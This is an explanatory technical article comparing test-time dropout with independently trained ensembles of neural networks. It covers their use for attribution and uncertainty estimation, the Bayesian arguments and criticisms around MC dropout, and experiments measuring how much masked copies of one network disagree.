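# Test-time dropout as a cheap substitute for model ensembles in gradient-based attribution and uncertainty estimation

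## What is test-time dropout, and what does it replace?

Test-time dropout produces many slightly different outputs from a single trained neural network by switching off a random selection of the network's internal units on each run. The user then averages these outputs. Test-time dropout is a substitute for the older practice of training several networks separately and averaging their outputs, and it takes less computation. Both methods steady estimates of how far to trust a prediction and explanations of where the prediction came from.

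Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and its owner wants to know how much to rely on its output for a new photograph. The owner could train five networks and run each once, or train one network and run it 25 times, each time with a different random set of units switched off. The first option requires five rounds of training, five stored sets of weights and five runs per photograph, while the second requires one round of training, one set of weights and 25 runs. Training usually takes far more computation than running, so the second option looks attractive, but it is harder to tell whether 25 runs of one network are as useful as five networks.

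### Weights, gradients and seeds

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. In a classifier, a last step called the softmax turns the final scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Training begins from random weights. The software runs a small batch of examples through the network, compares the outputs with the right answers and computes the loss, a single number that measures the error. It then works backward through the layers to compute the gradient, a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone increased slightly. The software moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the whole process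 many thousands of times. After training, anyone with the network can also compute the gradient of one output with respect to the weights or the input pixels to find out what that output depends on.

Several parts of this procedure are random. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists the starting weights, the order of the examples and data augmentation, which means random alterations to the training examples. Programs draw all of these from a generator that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value, the random seed, so a new seed gives new starting weights and a new order of examples. Reusing a seed should reproduce the same network, but in the experiments of *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), runs with identical seeds for the starting weights and the batches still produced different trained models. Low-level computing libraries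 can add small variations that no seed controls. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* reports a variation of 0.003% of the output in a test of one operation, and says that turning off this nondeterminism slowed the library under test by about 15%.

Such small differences matter because early training magnifies them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to some point, made two copies, slightly changed the weights of one, and then trained both with the same data order and augmentation. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the copies reach different solutions, but the same change later was not. Networks that started from pre-trained weights were orders of magnitude more stable than those that started from random weights.

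Networks that differ only in their random seed can be about equally accurate overall and still fail on different images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network design 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and varied only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points between fully trained runs. Results on individual images varied much more. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs, so whether a single run gets it right is largely a matter of chance. Jordan also found that a run's error on one image had almost no bearing on its chances of error on another.

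### The independent ensemble

An independent ensemble, also called a deep ensemble, is a set of networks of the same design, trained separately from different seeds, whose outputs are averaged. The standard recipe comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). They trained five networks by default, each on the full dataset, and averaged the predicted probabilities. They relied on random starting weights and random shuffling to make the networks differ. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, a popular method with other kinds of model, made their results worse.

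If a score varies between networks with variance σ² because of the seed, its average over *I* independently trained networks has variance σ²/*I*. With five networks, the standard deviation falls to about 45% of its original size. But averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs between networks. For the CIFAR-10 image that 36.2% of runs got right, a very large ensemble would show that about 36% of networks favour the correct class, regardless of the seeds used, but it would not make the image easier to classify.

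Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. One network ranked the wrong class first for 22.2% of the test images, an ensemble of five for 19.1% and an ensemble of ten for 18.7%. The first four extra networks reduced the error by about three percentage points and the next five by less than half a point, which helps to explain why ensembles of five remain common. A recent survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), describes independent ensembles as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty estimates and identifies the resources they require as their main limitation. Training, memory and storage all grow in proportion to the number of networks.

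### Dropout during training and after it

Dropout began as a remedy for overfitting, the tendency of large networks to fit chance patterns in their training data. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) switch off randomly chosen units while the network trains. Each unit stays on with probability *q*, independently of the others, with a new random draw for every training example. A unit therefore cannot rely on particular other units to correct its mistakes. *q* is commonly 0.5 for units inside the network and higher for inputs.

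One such random choice is a dropout mask. In symbols, if a unit's normal output is *h*, the masked output is

*h̃ = r · h / q*,

where *r* is 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise. The division by *q* keeps the average level of the signal unchanged. Take a unit with output 2 and *q* = 0.5. Under half of the masks it passes on 0 and under the other half it passes on 4, so the next layer still receives 2 on average. A network with *n* units that can drop out has 2ⁿ possible masks, and each of them defines a thinner network that shares its weights with all the others.

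The meaning of *p* varies between sources. Srivastava and colleagues use it for the probability of keeping a unit. PyTorch's *Dropout*, the documentation page for the dropout layer in a widely used software library, defines it as the probability of dropping a unit, so *q* = 1 − *p*. The scaling differs too. Srivastava and colleagues' main version shrinks the weights after training, whereas the formula above enlarges the outputs during training. The two versions are equivalent if the training settings are adjusted suitably.

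Practitioners usually turn dropout off after training, so all units are active and the network gives the same output each time for the same input, apart from any hardware noise. Srivastava and colleagues justified this as a quick approximation to averaging over all the thinned networks. They noted that sampling many masks and averaging the predictions would be "more correct" but would take a lot of computation.

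Test-time dropout means leaving dropout on after training, running the same input under many dropout masks and averaging the outputs. This takes more compute than a single pass. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) named the procedure MC dropout, where MC stands for Monte Carlo, the general term for estimating a quantity by random sampling. The paper also interpreted the procedure in terms of Bayesian statistics and proposed using the spread of the outputs to measure the model's uncertainty. A network already trained with dropout needs no changes or retraining.

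A masked pass is one run of the network under one dropout mask. Computing a prediction takes only a forward run, while computing a gradient takes a forward run and then a backward run, with the same units turned off in both.

*Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses two symbols to describe any mixture of the two practices. *I* is the number of independently trained models, and *D* is the number of masked versions of each. Five networks that each run once with dropout off are an ordinary independent ensemble with *I* = 5. One network run under 25 masks has *I* = 1 and *D* = 25. Five networks run under five masks each also make 25 runs, with *I* = 5 and *D* = 5. Other papers use *M* for the number of networks and *T* for the number of passes.

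Averaging over dropout masks cannot remove the effects of the training seed, because every pass uses the same weights, trained from one seed. As a result, 25 masked passes reduce the standard deviation less than 25 independent networks would. Averaging that many independent networks would cut it to a fifth of its original size, which is better than five networks can do.

### Three things to want from an ensemble

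The owner of the cat-and-dog network might want to know which training photographs led it to output "cat". Training data attribution gives every training example a score for its influence on a chosen output. The most direct way to measure this influence is to remove the example, train again and see how the output changes. Deng and colleagues point out that methods based on retraining typically need thousands of training runs. Gradient-based methods avoid most of that work. Roughly, they compare the gradient for a training example with the gradient for the output. If the two point the same way, a training step on the example probably also pushed the output up.

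Gradients depend on the weights, and the weights depend on the seed, so attributions from another training run can rank the same photographs differently. Researchers therefore average attributions over more networks than the five usual for predictions. Some experiments in *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a gradient-based attribution method of that name, use 100 independently trained models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) averages its attribution scores for CIFAR-10 over as many as 30.

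Feature attribution scores each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, rather than each training example, by its influence on the output. For images, the scores are usually shown as a saliency map, a picture in which the influential pixels stand out. The simplest method uses the gradient of a class score, such as the score for "cat", with respect to every pixel. Five networks produce five maps of the same photograph, and one network run with 25 different dropout masks produces 25 maps. In either case, the user can average the maps into one.

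An ensemble can also estimate uncertainty. The softmax probability from a single network is a poor measure of uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani show that it can be close to one for inputs far from the training data, where the network has no basis for confidence. An ensemble adds information because its members' predictions may differ.

Suppose all five networks give "cat" a probability of 0.60 for a blurred photograph. For a photograph of an unusual breed, three give 0.98 and two give 0.03, so the average is also 0.60. With the blurred photograph, every network gives the same intermediate probability, which suggests aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the data. More training photographs would not help much. The predictions for the unusual breed are confident but contradictory, which suggests epistemic uncertainty. This comes from limited data or limited knowledge of the right model, and more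 photographs of the breed could reduce it.

A standard calculation separates noise from epistemic uncertainty. It uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, from 0 bits for a certain outcome to 1 bit for an even choice between two. The entropy of the averaged prediction represents the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions represents the noise, and the difference is the epistemic part. Both photographs have a total of 0.97 bits, which is all noise for the blurred one but only about 0.16 bits of noise and 0.81 bits of epistemic uncertainty for the unusual breed. Test-time dropout uses the same calculation, with 25 masked outputs in place of the five networks' outputs. If the masked outputs differ too little, the calculation underestimates the epistemic part.

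Gillis and Trappenberg call the division between noise and ignorance a modelling convention, not a property of the data, because the same variation can count as noise under one choice of model and inputs and as ignorance under another. For instance, a second photograph of the blurred animal might remove uncertainty that had looked like irreducible noise.

Nobody can look up the true uncertainty of a prediction, so researchers judge the stated probabilities against what turned out to be correct. Three measures recur:

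- Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, which researchers usually compute by grouping predictions of similar confidence.
- Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over the test examples; higher is better, though many papers reverse the sign.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the truth, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others; lower is better.

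A model can have a low calibration error and still be uninformative. With ten equally common classes, a model that always assigns 10% to each is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish between the classes. Log-likelihood and the Brier score penalise such a model because they also reward assigning high probability to the correct class.

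## Why should masked copies of one network act like an ensemble?

Two arguments support treating masked passes as members of an ensemble. The first is that dropout trains an enormous collection of networks at once, and each mask selects one of them. The second is that each mask gives a random sample from a Bayesian probability distribution over the network's weights. Both give a reason to trust the mean of the masked outputs, but only the second gives a reason to interpret their spread as uncertainty.

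### Averaging over thinned networks

Srivastava and colleagues would ideally have averaged predictions over every possible setting of the weights, with each setting counted in proportion to its probability given the training data. That takes too much computation for a large network, so they settled for an equally weighted average over the 2ⁿ thinned networks that can be made by masking subsets of a network's n units. Each training example updates one of these directly and many others through the shared weights.

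A classifier with one layer is the simplest case in which a single run with dropout off can replace this average. Each class score is a sum of inputs times weights. A mask removes some terms from the sum, and the division by *q* makes up for them on average, so the average score over all masks equals the score with dropout off. Applying the softmax to the average scores gives the same probabilities as taking the geometric mean of the masked copies' probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to one.

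Suppose two masked copies of a network that classifies images as "cat" or "dog" give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The arithmetic mean is 0.7. The geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67 for "cat" and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.22 for "dog", which become 0.75 and 0.25 when rescaled to sum to 1. The geometric mean gives the more confident copy more influence.

This shortcut is exact for a single softmax layer but approximate for deep networks with nonlinear units. In *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) tested the approximation in networks small enough to run every mask. Each network had two hidden layers of ten units, which gives 2²⁰ masks, or about a million. They trained 50 such networks on each of seven two-class tasks, such as telling a handwritten 1 from a 7. The error rate with dropout off did not differ significantly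 from that of the exact geometric mean on any task. Switching from the geometric to the arithmetic mean changed the error rate by at most 0.75 percentage points.

One run with dropout off already comes close to the average over many masks, so there is less reason to run many masks just to get a better prediction. Masked passes are more useful for measuring the spread of the outputs, which this shortcut cannot supply. They are also more useful for averaging a quantity such as a gradient, because the reasoning about softmax scores that supports the shortcut does not carry over to gradients.

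### Shared weights and bagging

Dropout resembles bagging, an older ensemble method that trains each member on its own random resample of the data. Warde-Farley and colleagues list three differences:

- Dropout's members share weights, so they do not really learn from separate datasets.
- Training stops when the ensemble as a whole starts to overfit, whether or not the individual members have finished learning. Most of them never receive a single update of their own.
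- Dropout combines the members with the geometric-mean shortcut, whereas bagging averages their predictions explicitly.

One experiment tested whether sharing weights matters by training 360 separate networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had its own resample of the data and one random mask, which stayed fixed throughout training and testing. Together, the 360 networks misclassified 1.66% of the test digits, while a single network trained with ordinary dropout misclassified 1.06%. The comparison somewhat favours dropout, because the training settings were tuned for it and reused for the separate networks. Still, averaging over many masked networks does not seem enough to explain dropout's accuracy, and sharing weights apparently makes the individual networks better.

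A further experiment used the same random masks, but each update improved the joint prediction of all the thinned networks instead of the prediction of the one under the current mask. This brought no discernible gain over training without dropout, so noise alone does not explain dropout's benefit either. Each thinned network apparently has to learn to predict well by itself.

These results are partly encouraging for test-time dropout, since an ensemble needs competent members. But those members must also make different mistakes, and masked copies of one network may be too similar to do so because they share weights.

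Equal weighting also has a drawback, because a Bayesian average would give more weight to networks that fit the data better. Srivastava and colleagues compared the two approaches on a genetics task with 2,932 training examples. On a quality score in bits, where higher is better, an ordinary network reached 440, a dropout network 567 and a Bayesian neural network 623, so dropout closed about two thirds of the gap between the ordinary and Bayesian networks.

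### From masked weights to a Bayesian prediction

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution *p*(*W*) over the weights before any data arrive. The training inputs *X* and outputs *Y* turn it into a posterior, *p*(*W* | *X*, *Y*), which favours weights that fit the data. The prediction for a new input *x*\* averages over the posterior:

*p*(*y*\* | *x*\*, *X*, *Y*) = ∫ *p*(*y*\* | *x*\*, *W*) *p*(*W* | *X*, *Y*) d*W*.

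If the posterior still allows very different weights, the predictions vary, and that variation is the epistemic uncertainty. The exact posterior is impractical to compute for a large network, so variational inference replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

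Gal and Ghahramani chose the family that dropout itself generates. Their derivation runs as follows.

1. Take a layer's trained weight matrix *M*, and multiply each column, which holds the weights leading out of one unit, by a random *z* that equals 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise. The result is a random matrix *W*. Call its distribution *A*(*W*).
2. Choose *M* to bring *A* as close as possible to the posterior. This amounts to minimising −∫ *A*(*W*) log *p*(*Y* | *X*, *W*) d*W* + KL(*A*(*W*) ‖ *p*(*W*)). The first term measures how badly the masked networks fit the data on average, and the second penalises departures from the prior.
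3. Split the first term into a sum over the *N* training examples, and estimate each part with a single random mask. The estimate is the loss of one example in one masked pass, which dropout training computes anyway.
4. Approximate the second term, for a Gaussian prior, by a multiple of the squared weights, (*q l*²/2)‖*M*‖², plus a similar term for the constants that units add to their sums. A larger *l* means a prior that holds the weights closer to zero. Penalties of this form are common in ordinary training under the name of weight decay.
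5. Divide everything by *Nτ*, where 1/*τ* is the assumed variance of the noise in the data. The result is the usual dropout loss with a weight decay of *λ* = *q l*²/(2*Nτ*).

On this reading, anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has already carried out approximate Bayesian inference. To predict a number for a new input, the user runs *D* masks, collects the outputs *ŷ*₁ to *ŷ*_D, and computes

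mean ≈ (1/*D*) Σ *ŷ*_d

variance ≈ 1/*τ* + (1/*D*) Σ *ŷ*_d² − mean².

If four masks give 1, 2, 2 and 3, the mean is 2 and the variance across masks, which represents epistemic uncertainty, is 0.5. With *τ* = 4, the noise adds 0.25, for a total variance of 0.75.

Gal and Ghahramani also describe dropout as an approximation to a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and the predictions of the usual versions become less certain farther from the training data.

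### A spread that need not shrink

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, but Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread across dropout masks need not. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives a short proof. Training minimises an average loss over the examples. Copying every example a thousand times leaves that average unchanged, so the best weights stay the same. The dropout rate also stays the same, because the user fixed it in advance. In this setting, which Osband and colleagues call "somewhat contrived", the masked outputs therefore have exactly the same spread whether each example appears once or a thousand times.

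A model with a single weight makes the problem concrete. Let *y* = *wx*, and apply dropout to the input. The masked output is *rwx*/*q*, which has mean *wx* and variance

*w*²*x*²(1 − *q*)/*q*.

With *w* = 2, *x* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, the output is 2.22 in 90% of passes and 0 in the rest, so the variance is 4 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.44. The formula does not include the number of training examples, which could affect the variance only through *w*. According to Srivastava and colleagues' analysis of linear regression, dropout training in this model makes *w* equal to *q* times the best-fitting slope. More data from the same source would leave that slope roughly unchanged.

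*Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, gives the exact posterior for linear regression with a noise variance of 1 and a standard normal prior. If all *N* training inputs equal 1, the exact variance of the prediction at *x* = 1 is 1/(*N* + 1). The table compares this with the variance across masks and shows the dropout rate that would make the two equal if *w* stayed at 2.

| Training examples | Exact variance | Variance across masks at a 10% rate | Rate needed to match |
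|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.44 | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.44 | 0.025% |

The formula also implies that the masks show no uncertainty when the slope is zero, even after one example. The exact variance, however, does not depend on the slope.

Osband's proof holds the weight decay fixed, whereas in step 5 above it falls as *N* grows. This difference doesn't help defend dropout, because weaker weight decay lets the weight grow towards its limit and the spread then rises slightly with more data.

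### A spread that need not widen in the gaps

An estimate of epistemic uncertainty should also be larger where training data are missing. *Pathologies of Factorised Gaussian and MC Dropout Posteriors in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that dropout cannot always achieve this in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. In some simple situations, such a network with dropout cannot both fit two well-separated clusters of data confidently and be less certain between them.

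This follows from the one-weight formula, at least when only the hidden units drop out. The masks are independent, so the variance of the output is a sum of one-weight variances, (1 − *q*)/*q* × Σ *v*_j² *h*_j(*x*)², where *h*_j is the output of hidden unit *j* and *v*_j is the weight that follows it. As *x* moves along a line, each *h*_j² is either flat at zero or curves upward. Their weighted sum therefore never curves downward, so the spread anywhere between the clusters is at most the larger of its values at the two ends.

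The proof doesn't cover deeper networks, but they can behave in much the same way. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted networks with two hidden layers to 15, 50 or 150 points from a known curve, with a gap in the middle of the data. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network increased in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the spread across dropout masks stayed nearly constant. In a two-dimensional version with 10,000 training points, the network made large errors inside the region without data, but the spread there was no larger than elsewhere.

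They also repeated the one-dimensional experiment with different random seeds. Every network had the same flat spread, but their mean predictions disagreed, most where data were scarce. Pooling predictions from several seeds restored much of the widening seen with the Bayesian methods. So in this experiment, differences between training seeds reflected missing data in a way that differences between masks did not. The problems were small and artificial, and Djupskås and colleagues want further experiments before anyone rejects the method outright.

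Gal and Ghahramani had reported a more favourable result. They trained a ReLU network on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, and the spread of its predictions grew beyond the end of the record. Based on the one-weight formula, this may only be because ReLU outputs can keep growing as the input moves away from the training data, which increases the spread. With tanh units, whose outputs level off, the spread was so small that they drew the uncertainty band at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

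### Tuning or learning the dropout rate

The main reply to Osband is that the dropout rate should depend on the data. A user can train networks at several rates and keep the network with the best log-likelihood on held-out examples. *Deep Insights* supports this for linear regression by showing that the best rate goes to zero as the amount of data grows without limit, and the spread goes to zero with it.

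In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept that a fixed dropout rate is a problem, which they call a "degeneracy". A network with a fixed rate can reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, which must also fit the data. Their method learns the rate with the weights during training. Because a mask of zeros and ones has no gradient with respect to the rate, they replace it with values between 0 and 1 that mostly lie close to the ends. They also restore a term in the Bayesian objective that ordinary dropout training can ignore. This term pushes the rate towards 0.5, more strongly in larger networks, while more data push it towards zero.

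They tested the method on noisy points from a straight line, using networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The learned dropout rates were close to 0.5 with 10 points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, where the epistemic spread was also smaller. The rate therefore responds to the amount of data, but it remained high for such a simple problem. Osband and colleagues reply that learning the rate improves the approximation in the limit, but with no guarantee of how fast it improves or how far it remains from the exact answer.

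Learning the dropout rate matters most when a program compares uncertainty over time. *BFBrain* (2023) applies active learning, which uses the current model's uncertainty to choose new training data, to a problem in particle physics. It uses Concrete Dropout because a fixed rate would make comparisons between rounds of training "nonsensical". But Concrete Dropout has to be in place during training, so it can't simply be applied to a network that is already trained. And because it learns one rate per layer, it can't directly raise the spread for some inputs and lower it for others.

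Learning the dropout rate can also go wrong. In experiments with four-layer networks, *Deep Insights* reports that the Bayesian objective was a good guide to test log-likelihood under two assumed noise levels. Under a third, it favoured a rate of 0.5 over no dropout, even though 0.5 gave a worse log-likelihood. One possible explanation the chapter gives is that the dropout rate may be part of the model rather than the approximation to its posterior.

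### Is the approximation Bayesian at all?

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, take up a similar idea and conclude that MC dropout is "essentially non-Bayesian". They fitted a regression model with ten weights, for which they could calculate the exact posterior. Dropout can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings of those weights. None matched the true weights, so the approximation assigned them zero probability, and its KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite. Approximations with bell-shaped distributions had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2.

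The infinite value points to a gap in the derivation. *A*(*W*) puts all its probability on separate points, whereas the posterior is continuous and gives each single point zero probability. *Variational Bayesian Dropout Pitfalls and Fixes* concludes that the objective is therefore ill-defined. The original derivation avoids the problem by replacing each point with a very narrow bell curve, but *Deep Insights* acknowledges that the bound behind the method loosens as the curves narrow and diverges when their width reaches zero.

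However, this is a harsh test, because an independent ensemble of five networks is also just five points and would assign zero probability to the truth too. Another criticism from Le Folgoc and colleagues better distinguishes the two methods. Each member of an independent ensemble is trained separately, whereas dropout training finds one set of weights and gets every other point by setting some of them to zero. The dropout approximation therefore has many separate peaks even when the true posterior has only one.

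They propose a different interpretation, in which every weight has an on/off switch. Training finds a single best value for each weight, as in ordinary non-Bayesian training, and the switches keep their prior probabilities regardless of the data. This explains the one-weight example, where the variance of 0.44 comes entirely from a switch that the data never influence.

### What is left without the Bayesian reading

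The dispute has affected practice unevenly. Yang and Yee (2023), in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task*, cite it as their reason for excluding test-time dropout from their main study of missile aerodynamics. In astronomy, *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) still labels the variance across masks "epistemic" and uses the dropout rate from training. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) presents the method as Bayesian and uses a rate of 12.5% because it gave the best accuracy, within a peak that ran from 8% to 18%. In the one-weight model with *w* fixed, the variance at 18% is 2.5 times the variance at 8%, so accuracy is a poor way to choose between those two rates if the size of the spread matters.

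The procedure does not depend on the Bayesian argument. Wu and Williamson (2024), in *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation*, note that one can equally read it as an approximation to an independent ensemble. The thinned networks still make reasonable predictions, and averaging over *D* random masks cuts the variance due to the masks by a factor of *D*. Part of this reduction is not a real gain, because the masks introduced that variance. In the one-weight model, averaging over many masks returns *wx*, the output with dropout off. Any real benefit must come from the nonlinear parts of a network, where the average over masks can differ from the unmasked result.

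The Bayesian interpretation matters little for attribution. Someone who averages influence scores or saliency maps over masks needs the average to be more accurate than a single score or map, and can test that directly without interpreting the spread. It matters more for uncertainty estimates, because without it the spread measures how sensitive an output is to missing units at a chosen rate. The spread may still be larger for inputs that the network gets wrong, but only a comparison with known answers can show whether it is, and whether its size is right.

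## How different are masked copies from independently trained networks?

Masked copies of one network make much more similar predictions than independently trained networks do. This limits the benefit of averaging over masks, because averaging cancels errors only where the copies' errors differ.

### Shared errors survive averaging

Suppose a score depends on both the training seed and the dropout mask. Let σ²_mask be the typical variance between masks within one network, and σ²_seed the variance that remains between networks after averaging each one over all its masks. For *I* networks with *D* random masks each, the variance of the overall average is

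σ²_seed / *I* + σ²_mask / (*I* × *D*).

If the variance between seeds is σ²_seed = 4 and the variance between masks is σ²_mask = 1, averaging one network over 25 masks gives a variance of 4.04, while averaging five networks over five masks each gives 0.84. Adding masks to a single network cannot reduce the variance below 4, and it improves on one pass with dropout off only if the masked average varies less between seeds than the unmasked output does.

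Diversity also has to be weighed against the quality of the members. Zhang, Gao and Sabuncu (2021), in *Ex uno plures*, use a standard result called the error–ambiguity decomposition to explain why MC dropout does worse than independent ensembles. For squared error, it states that

error of the average = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their mean.

If the true value is 10 and two ensemble members predict 8 and 14, their squared errors average 10, but their mean of 11 has a squared error of 1. Two members that predict 12 and 14 have the same average squared error, but their mean of 13 has a squared error of 9 because both are wrong in the same direction.

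Independently trained networks can share errors too. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their common prediction is wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) reports an example with ten such networks that predict how a bumper beam deforms. At one point on the beam in one test run, the networks agreed closely but shared a bias, so the correct value lay within two standard deviations of their mean only 5% of the time.

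### Modes and basins

A network's loss landscape is its loss as a function of all its weights. If we picture the loss as height, training moves downhill towards a low region. A mode is a distinct solution that training can reach, and a basin is the region of low loss around it.

Mixing the weights of several networks can test whether they share a basin, a connected region of low loss. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Good is a Single Basin?* with five independently trained networks that classify CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The networks averaged 73.4% accuracy. Averaging their predictions raised this to 78.2%, but averaging their weights in random proportions lowered it by 68 percentage points. The networks had evidently reached separate regions of low loss, with higher loss between them.

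Networks with different weights can still make the same predictions. For example, reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, changes a network's position in the loss landscape but not its output. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that independently trained graph neural networks, which process data made of nodes and links, had different weights but computed nearly the same function. They kept agreeing on shifted data, where their errors grew. An ensemble therefore needs members whose predictions differ, however far apart their weights are.

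### Sampling around one trained network

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) is the founding study of this question. It uses "mode" to mean a distinct function rather than a distinct set of weights. Fort et al. trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-10: a small convolutional network (64% test accuracy), a medium one (70%) and a deeper residual network (90%). They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 and ran some later tests on ImageNet.

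One study compared independently trained networks with samples taken around a single trained network. For the dropout samples, the researchers repeatedly chose a random probability of keeping each unit and applied a mask with that probability. For the other samples, they moved the weights in random directions or drew new weights from two kinds of Gaussian distribution fitted to the weights from the last stretch of training.

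Their main measure was disagreement, the fraction of test images to which two networks assign different classes. They divided it by the error rate, 1 − *a*, where *a* is the sample's accuracy, because less accurate networks can disagree on more images. For example, if a sample with 90% accuracy disagrees with its parent on 5% of images, the normalised disagreement is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5.

They then plotted this diversity against accuracy, with two theoretical curves for comparison. The lower curve describes a copy whose predictions are the parent's with random changes, and the upper curve describes a network whose errors are unrelated to the parent's. With ten classes, a parent at 90% accuracy and a copy at 85%, the copy would disagree with the parent on 5.6% of images on the lower curve and 23.3% on the upper one, or 0.38 and 1.56 after normalisation.

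On these plots, the samples around one network formed groups clearly separate from the independently trained networks. The samples became more diverse mainly by becoming less accurate. Independent networks were highly accurate and disagreed much more, although they did not reach the upper curve either. A separate map, which places similar sets of predictions close together, showed the dropout samples clustered around their parent network and away from the other training runs.

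The small and medium networks were trained with a dropout rate of only 3%, and a randomly chosen rate could be much higher, so this is not a direct test of ordinary test-time dropout. Comparing diversity at a given accuracy partly accounts for the difference, but it does not show how a network behaves at its training rate.

Fort and colleagues also modelled how samples lose accuracy as they become more diverse. In the version of the model that best fitted their samples around a residual network on CIFAR-100, a disturbance that changed 5% of the correct predictions would change about half of the wrong ones. Disagreement between such samples could therefore be a useful sign of error even if averaging them corrects few errors.

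The contrast between independent networks and samples around one network was larger on unfamiliar data. Fort and colleagues showed the medium network photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, which match none of the CIFAR-10 classes. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all members predict the same probabilities and grows as their predictions differ more. It was 0.384 between independent runs. Within a single run, it was 0.155 for random directions, 0.153 for networks saved at different points in training, and 0.087 and 0.034 for the two Gaussian methods.

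Fort and colleagues give no SVHN figure for dropout, but *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports one for a different network. On familiar images, from the CIFAR-10 test set, divergence was 0.022 for MC dropout and 0.037 for an independent ensemble, so the masks produced about 60% of the ensemble's divergence. On SVHN, the figures were 0.122 and 0.277, or about 44%.

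Fort and colleagues compared a single network, samples around it, an independent ensemble, and an ensemble with samples around every member. Sampling within a run and training independently had complementary benefits, although independent training contributed more. Fort and colleagues describe these combinations for random directions, Gaussian samples and averaged weights, but not for dropout, so the result supports combining masks with independent networks only by analogy.

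### Why masked copies agree

Zhang and colleagues compared 30 masked passes of one residual network, at an ordinary dropout rate, with five independent networks. To test a possible reason for the masked copies' similarity, they also used fixed, non-overlapping masks to divide a single network into five subnetworks, each with a fifth of the weights, and trained each subnetwork separately.

The agreement score in the table measures the extent to which members are right and wrong on the same images. It is 1 if this is true of every image and 0 if it happens only as often as expected by chance.

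| Dataset and members | Average accuracy of members | Accuracy after averaging | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 30 random masks | 93.4% | 94.4% | 0.708 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 separate subnetworks | 93.2% | 94.3% | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 independent networks | 93.4% | 94.8% | 0.581 |
| CIFAR-100, 30 random masks | 71.3% | 73.3% | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 separate subnetworks | 71.4% | 75.1% | 0.655 |
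| CIFAR-100, 5 independent networks | 72.7% | 76.7% | 0.652 |

On CIFAR-10, the masked copies were individually as accurate as the independent networks but less accurate after averaging, which suggests a lack of diversity. On CIFAR-100, lower individual accuracy also contributed. The masked copies were individually 1.4 percentage points less accurate, and averaging added only 2.0 points, compared with 4.0 for the independent networks.

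The separate subnetworks were almost as diverse as independent networks, so masking units does not by itself make copies agree. Zhang and colleagues attribute the copies' similarity to shared weights and joint training, and *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) also suggests that joint training makes predictions uniform. The experiment with separate subnetworks removed both weight sharing and joint training, so it cannot show which matters more.

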